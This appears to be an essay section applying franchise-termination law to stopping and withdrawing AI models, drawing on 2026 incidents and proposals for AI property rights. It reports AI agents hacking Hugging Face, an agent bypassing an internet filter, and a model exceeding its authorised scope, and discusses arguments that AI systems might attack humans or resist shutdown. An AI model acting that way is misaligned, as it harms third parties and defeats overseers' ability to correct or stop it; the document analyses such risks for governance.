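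Much of this account comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how people see the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives some independent support, but its three investigators had only six days at OpenAI's offices. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The explanation based on earlier training therefore depends mainly on OpenAI's analysis.

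The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has called for investigations into whether developers can trace such behaviour to particular training runs and whether their planned fixes address the cause. Without knowing the cause, a developer cannot tell whether a corrected model is safe to use again.

### The companies behind the agents

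Unlike an instance, a deploying company has revenue to lose and managers who care about it. Suppose the travel company earns $20,000 a month from its refund agents and could save $15,000 by dropping the human approval that the developer requires for large refunds. If the developer cut off its access and the company needed three months to move to another developer's model, it would lose $60,000. A 25 per cent chance of losing access would be enough to deter the company from dropping the check.

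If the travel company could switch to an equally good model in a week, it would lose only about $5,000, so even certain withdrawal would not deter it. The threat therefore works best against companies that would find it hard to switch, as it does against a McDonald's owner who would lose the building too. Those companies are also the easiest to exploit. A developer that wanted to sell its own refund service could use a minor breach as an excuse to cut off the travel company.

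The developer has even more at stake if the fault lies in the model, because withdrawing the model means losing sales to all its customers. Kolt cites an argument that AI companies may be very sensitive to reputational damage. But the developer usually decides for itself whether to withdraw a model, and the same losses that make the threat matter may also make it hesitate. A franchisor in the same position would have to close every restaurant in its chain because of a mistake in its own manual.

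In July, OpenAI was both the developer and the company running the agents, so no contract prevented it from stopping them, just as a franchisor needs no good cause to give orders in a restaurant it owns. But it lacked a clear procedure. OpenAI says it is now clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

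Hadfield and Koh discuss requiring any AI agent that enters into contracts to be registered to a person or firm that is legally responsible for its actions. The potential loss would then fall on somebody who takes it seriously. But the law rarely holds people liable for what they could not have foreseen or prevented, and employers of human agents are usually responsible only for acts within the agents' authority. If a user tells an AI agent to make $1 million, it is hard to say which of its later actions the user authorised.

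Those rules also come from the common law tradition of countries such as Britain and the US. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of the field, criticises work on AI agents for relying on that tradition and leaving out other legal systems. A travel company operating in several countries would need to know which country's rules applied, as a franchisee does when her contract names another state's law.

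*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) uses agency law to describe the harms to avoid and the goals to meet, but does not recommend applying that law's rules directly to AI agents. The franchise comparison may be most useful in the same way. A developer can adopt written standards and regular inspections without assuming that the agent fears termination.

### Giving AI systems a stake

Another possibility is to give the AI system something of its own to lose. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that agents hold their own digital wallets, make binding agreements and build reputations from records of their past performance. Hadfield and Koh consider treating agents as legal persons, like companies, with assets that a court could seize.

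The effect depends partly on who provides the assets. If the travel company put $10,000 in an agent's account and a court seized it, the company would bear the loss. The deposit would compensate the victim and give the company a reason to supervise the agent, even if the agent didn't care about the money. A company could weaken both effects by keeping very little in each account.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, go further and argue that AI systems should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They are concerned with future systems that can pursue long-term plans at least as well as people and whose goals differ from ours. The owner of such a system would want to switch it off or retrain it, and a system that expects this would be no worse off if the owner threatened to do so and carried out the threat. It is like a franchisee in her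 last year who knows that the franchisor will not renew her contract.

A game between humans and AI systems illustrates the problem. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone, and for humans, attacking includes shutting the AI system down. If neither attacks, both get 3,000 points. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would get more if neither attacked.

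Salib and Goldstein argue that a promise not to shut AI systems down would not solve this, because humans would gain by breaking it. Trade is different because both sides benefit from continuing it. With their numbers, trade would have to raise each side's payoff from peace above 5,000 points, so that neither gained by attacking a peaceful partner. The reasoning resembles Klein's account of when a franchisee should believe a franchisor's promise of future rents. Even with that much trade, each side would still do better to attack if it expected the other to attack, so they would also have to trust each other.

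Salib and Goldstein suggest that the law could recognise an AI system's contracts and property only while it refrains from using its wealth to become more dangerous. This is the closest of these proposals to a franchise contract, because the system would have something valuable to lose by breaking a rule. The system would also need protection against false accusations, because it would have less reason to comply if humans could cancel its rights on a pretext.

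Giving AI systems a stake raises strong objections. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who argues that a program that cared about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else. A travel agent that wanted money for itself might recommend the hotel that paid it the highest commission. Kolt adds that an agent designed to value its freedom would have reason to resist being shut down, which would undermine the power that the threat relies on.

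Wealth could also make an AI system more dangerous, since the system could use it to buy computing power or weapons. Salib and Goldstein accept this but reply that the danger depends on whether the system expects to gain more from conflict than from trade. They think conflict would be the better choice only for an extremely powerful system. This reasoning requires the system to calculate its interests correctly and humans to still have something it wants to buy. They also oppose giving AI systems rights to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private, because these rights would make the balance of power less stable.

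Copying complicates ownership as well. Salib and Goldstein suggest treating copies as a single decision-maker if they have identical goals and can coordinate. The agents in the Hugging Face incident coordinated well enough to carry out an attack over several days, but they also got in one another's way, and some refused to take part. If all the copies of a model shared one account, a court that seized it would punish the copies that had refused along with those that had attacked. If each copy had its own account, a copy that expected to be caught could transfer its money to another before the court acted.

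## What makes the withdrawal of an AI system credible?

A threat to withdraw an AI system matters only if people expect somebody to carry it out. Franchising suggests five conditions for that. Somebody has to detect the breach, as Wyndham's inspectors did at the Pooniwalas' hotels, and somebody needs the authority to act on it. A replacement has to exist, such as a new franchisee who can take over the restaurant. The withdrawing party must be able to bear the cost, which is harder for a small chain that gets much of its income from one owner. And the rule must be hard to waive, or the parties will drop it when it becomes inconvenient.

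The threat of withdrawal has to influence the companies that build and run AI agents, since an agent instance has little to lose. In 2026 several developers and one government stopped or restricted AI systems, and these cases met the conditions for credibility to very different degrees.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A franchisor that learns about a dirty restaurant from the newspapers is in a similar position.

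OpenAI then acted on its own authority. It paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI reacted faster in September. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got round a filter that restricted its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents in the summer, when OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was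 confident that it had additional safeguards, so it would judge for itself whether it had met the standard it had set.

Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI already had a replacement on sale, the earlier GPT-6 Astra, and no customer had yet built a business on the new model. The decision was more like refusing to approve a new restaurant than closing a busy one, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI would withdraw a model that many customers relied on.

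### A promise that the company can rewrite

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The policy ties the safeguards a model needs to its capabilities. Anthropic removed the promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

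A reasonable argument for the change is that a pledge binding only one company is expensive to keep and may do little good. Suppose a developer earns $3 billion a month and pauses for three months, and a third of its customers move to a rival. The pause costs it $3 billion, and the customers may end up with a model that is no safer. If every developer paused, the customers would have no rival to move to, and most of that loss would disappear.

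But the exception applies when the race is closest, which is also when a developer is most tempted to take risks. A hotel chain would not reassure guests by promising to enforce its cleaning standards except when its rivals were catching up.

Anthropic could also change the policy without asking anyone who relied on it, because it had written the policy itself. A franchisor usually cannot use its contract to avoid a relationship law.

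Anthropic paused some work even after dropping its pledge. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. A company may well stop dangerous work without having promised to, but the pledge would have made it easier for others to predict when Anthropic would do so.

### The order against Claude Fable 5

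The most abrupt withdrawal of the year began on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models Anthropic had launched days earlier. Mythos 5 is Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model, and Fable 5 is a version of it with additional safeguards for public use. Anthropic disabled both models for everybody, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026) advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they now needed nationality checks.

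The department cited national security. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a trusted partner of the government had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that CNN identified the partner as Amazon. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) mentions warnings from other companies too. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, so it risked losing some sales by reporting the problem.

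Anthropic obeyed the directive but disputed the evidence for it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the government had described the problem only verbally and given no specific details in its letter. As Anthropic understood it, someone had asked the model to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws. This turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic said no tester had found a general way to bypass the safeguards. It warned that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt the release of new frontier models.

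Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the government may have known more than it disclosed. But if Anthropic was right that other models could do the same work, the order did little for security, because an attacker could use one of them. Replacements help honest customers cope with a withdrawal, but they also help the people it was meant to stop.

The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to what the company called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers" (Fortune, 2026), which Engadget puts at around 100 organisations. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the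 model's return*. NDTV Profit notes that neither side detailed the technical changes behind the decision, so outsiders cannot tell what Anthropic fixed or whether anything needed fixing.

The Commerce Department had clear authority and no customers of its own to lose, so Anthropic had good reason to believe the department meant what it said. The same conditions gave the department less incentive to check its evidence before acting. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set by statute and based on technical facts.

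### The European Commission's power

The EU has a process of that kind. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can request information, test a model and ask the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in annual sales, the maximum would be $1.2 billion.

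Before the Commission asks for any of this, it can hold a structured discussion with the developer. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer legally binding. The developer normally has at least ten working days to respond, but the Commission can skip this step in an emergency. This procedure resembles a franchise default notice much more than the order against Fable 5 did.

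The developer cannot waive the rule, and the Commission does not depend on its sales. However, the withdrawal would apply only in Europe, and European companies that used the model would bear much of the cost. The Commission might therefore hesitate to ban a popular model, and developers will know this. Except in an emergency, a fine is probably the more believable threat.

### OpenAI and Cursor

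In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, a code editor that lets programmers choose between AI models from several developers. This is the closest parallel to terminating a franchisee, because Cursor was an independent business that had built part of its product on OpenAI's models. Cursor was not legally a franchisee, since it traded under its own name.

SpaceX, which already owned Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. OpenAI's contract with Cursor let OpenAI cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, which OpenAI published on 28 August, proposed ending Cursor's access to OpenAI's models on 12 November, giving the longest notice the contract provided for. Until then, Cursor would keep the existing models but get no new ones.

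OpenAI said it would pull its models from Cursor because it could not be confident that SpaceX would obey its terms of service. It pointed out that Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) explains that xAI had used the output of OpenAI's models to train its own, a practice called distillation.

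In its announcement, OpenAI was predicting that Cursor's new owner would break a rule, not accusing Cursor itself of having broken one. Franchisors deal with this risk by requiring their approval before an owner sells the business. OpenAI's right to cancel gave it similar protection after the sale. If a rule like New Jersey's had applied, OpenAI would probably have had to wait to cancel until Cursor broke the contract.

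When the 12 November cut-off date came, OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new one, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the editor Grok Build. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* that the editor now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including the Astra models that OpenAI had planned to withhold. OpenAI said the deal included stronger protections on the use of its models and their output but did not describe them. Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

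Neither side seems to have had much to gain from a break. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, said OpenAI served about 5 per cent of Cursor's customers, and Anthropic had promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. Cursor could have survived the loss, so the threat was fairly weak. OpenAI would have lost sales through a popular product while preparing to go public. Clubic reports that TechCrunch guessed at this as one reason OpenAI changed its mind, and suggested another possibility, that SpaceX wanted OpenAI as a customer for its data centres. Nobody has confirmed either.

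The result resembles a workout, with new promises in place of a termination. If the new protections are strict, the notice worked. If they are vague, other customers may conclude that OpenAI's notices are only the start of a negotiation. Those customers cannot tell how strict the protections are without seeing the terms.

### When to give notice

Customers can get months of notice when a company is in no hurry to retire an old model. OpenAI announced on 11 June 2026 that it would shut down GPT-5 and several other models on 11 December. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) describes six months as the company's usual notice period. Illinois and Iowa require franchisors to give the same notice before refusing renewal. Cursor got about eleven weeks' notice, and Fable 5's users got almost none.

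Whether a dangerous system should keep running during a notice period depends on what it could do in the meantime. Suppose a small travel company runs 200 instances that each handle 50 refunds a day and together save it $20,000 a day. If a fault makes them overpay by $50 on 1 per cent of the refunds, the company loses $5,000 a day and should keep them running while it fixes the fault. But if the instances have a 1 per cent chance each day of breaking into another company's systems and causing $3 million of damage, the expected harm is $30,000 a day, so somebody should stop them immediately.

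The travel company might not do so, because it would lose the $20,000 itself, while a stranger would bear the damage from a break-in unless a court made the company pay. The motorway restaurant posed the same problem, and this is the reason for giving the developer or a regulator the power to stop the instances. The developer may also hesitate, because it earns money from them.

Time to cure also makes sense only if the party that receives the notice can fix the problem. The travel company can restore a missing approval step in an afternoon, but it cannot retrain the model. If the fault is in the model, the notice and its deadline should go to the developer.

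Even when a breach can be cured, a long deadline can reward it, as it did for the restaurant owner who cut her cleaning. If the travel company had 30 days to restore human approval of large refunds, it could keep another month's savings. Minnesota's 24-hour deadline for breaches that damage a franchisor's goodwill is a better model here than its usual 60 days. For repeated breaches and the most serious misconduct, a developer could follow Illinois, which requires no chance to cure them.

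### An illustrative schedule

The hypothetical schedule below applies this reasoning to the travel company with 200 instances. No developer or regulator uses it, and the time limits are rough judgements.

| Ground | What stops, and who stops it | Time to fix | How work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instance attacks another system, evades monitoring or destroys records | The company or the developer stops all 200 within 15 minutes | None before the stop | The developer finds the cause, then restarts 10 instances |
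| Several instances make the same costly mistake | The company moves that type of refund to staff the same day | 10 working days | Staff check a sample of the corrected refunds |
| One instance makes an isolated mistake | The company stops that instance | None needed | A new instance takes over after staff check the others for the same mistake |
| The company removes a safety check, such as human approval | The developer blocks large refunds at once | 24 hours, then the developer cuts off access | The company proves that the check is back |
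| The company fails to keep records or pay its bills | Nothing at first | 30 days for records, 10 for bills | Normal service continues, but a third breach in 12 months ends the right to cure |
| The developer retires the model, or objects to the company's new owner | Nothing during the notice period | Six months' notice | The company moves to another model |

The schedule depends on the company noticing mistakes. If staff check 100 of the day's 10,000 refunds at random, and 1 per cent are wrong, they have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake on the first day. Checking 300 raises the chance to 95 per cent. A sample that small will usually miss rare but disastrous actions, such as a break-in, so the company also needs automatic alerts for those.

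Restarting with 10 instances limits the damage if the fix has failed. They would handle 1,000 refunds in two days, and staff could check them all. If the old fault still affected 1 per cent of cases, staff would almost certainly find it. The Commerce Department's decision to restore Mythos 5 first to about 100 organisations followed a similar logic, although that group could not have tested how the public would use Fable 5.

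The company also needs a way to carry on while the instances are off. If one person can process 80 refunds a day, 20 trained staff could handle 1,600 of the 10,000, perhaps the most urgent ones. Another developer's model could take more, but only if the company had tested it beforehand. When OpenAI retires a model, requests to it fail. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) reports that Google sends requests for some of its retired models to newer ones. This keeps the service running, but the company may never have checked how the newer model behaves. A developer that replaced a faulty model in this way during an emergency could introduce a new fault.

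Three further rules would make the schedule harder to abuse or ignore. Whoever orders an emergency stop would have to give written reasons within three days. Anthropic said the government had not done this in any detail over Fable 5. The person who approves a restart could not also be responsible for sales. The company and the developer could not agree in their contract to drop the table's emergency row, because it mostly protects other people.

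### Cutting off a customer for commercial reasons

A developer that can stop a dangerous system can also use that power against a competitor. OpenAI has its own coding tool, Codex, and the market research firm IDC (2026) argued that withdrawing from Cursor would strengthen Codex by removing a leading alternative way to use OpenAI's models. On this view, OpenAI was using access to its models to compete with Cursor. Truell said Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition*.

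Some evidence also supports OpenAI. Musk's admission about xAI gave it a specific reason to worry about SpaceX, and a company that wanted to damage a rival would have had little reason to give the maximum notice. OpenAI would also have let programmers keep using its models in Cursor by paying it directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) points out that features such as autocomplete and background agents would still have stopped working with those models. Programmers could have installed OpenAI's Codex extension in the editor, which would have benefited OpenAI's own product. OpenAI probably had both motives, and a court applying the approach in *Dayan* would not have tried to separate them as long as OpenAI had a valid ground.

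Cursor was well protected because it offered models from several developers, but a business that used only one developer's models could lose nearly everything. If moving to another model would cost the travel company $60,000, the developer could threaten to cut it off unless it paid almost that much more in fees.

The law offers such a business little help. The Next Web (2026) explains that EU rules let cloud customers switch providers on two months' notice, but nobody has ruled on whether access to an AI model counts as a cloud service. Even if it does, the rules don't protect customers whose provider withdraws the service. The programmers who used OpenAI's models through Cursor had about 75 days' notice only because of a contract between two other companies.

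A good-cause rule like New Jersey's would give these businesses more security, but a developer might then hesitate to stop a dangerous system for fear of being sued. It would be safer to let the developer stop the system first and make it pay damages later if the danger turns out to be a pretext. The travel company would still be without its agents during the court case, and a small business might not survive that long.
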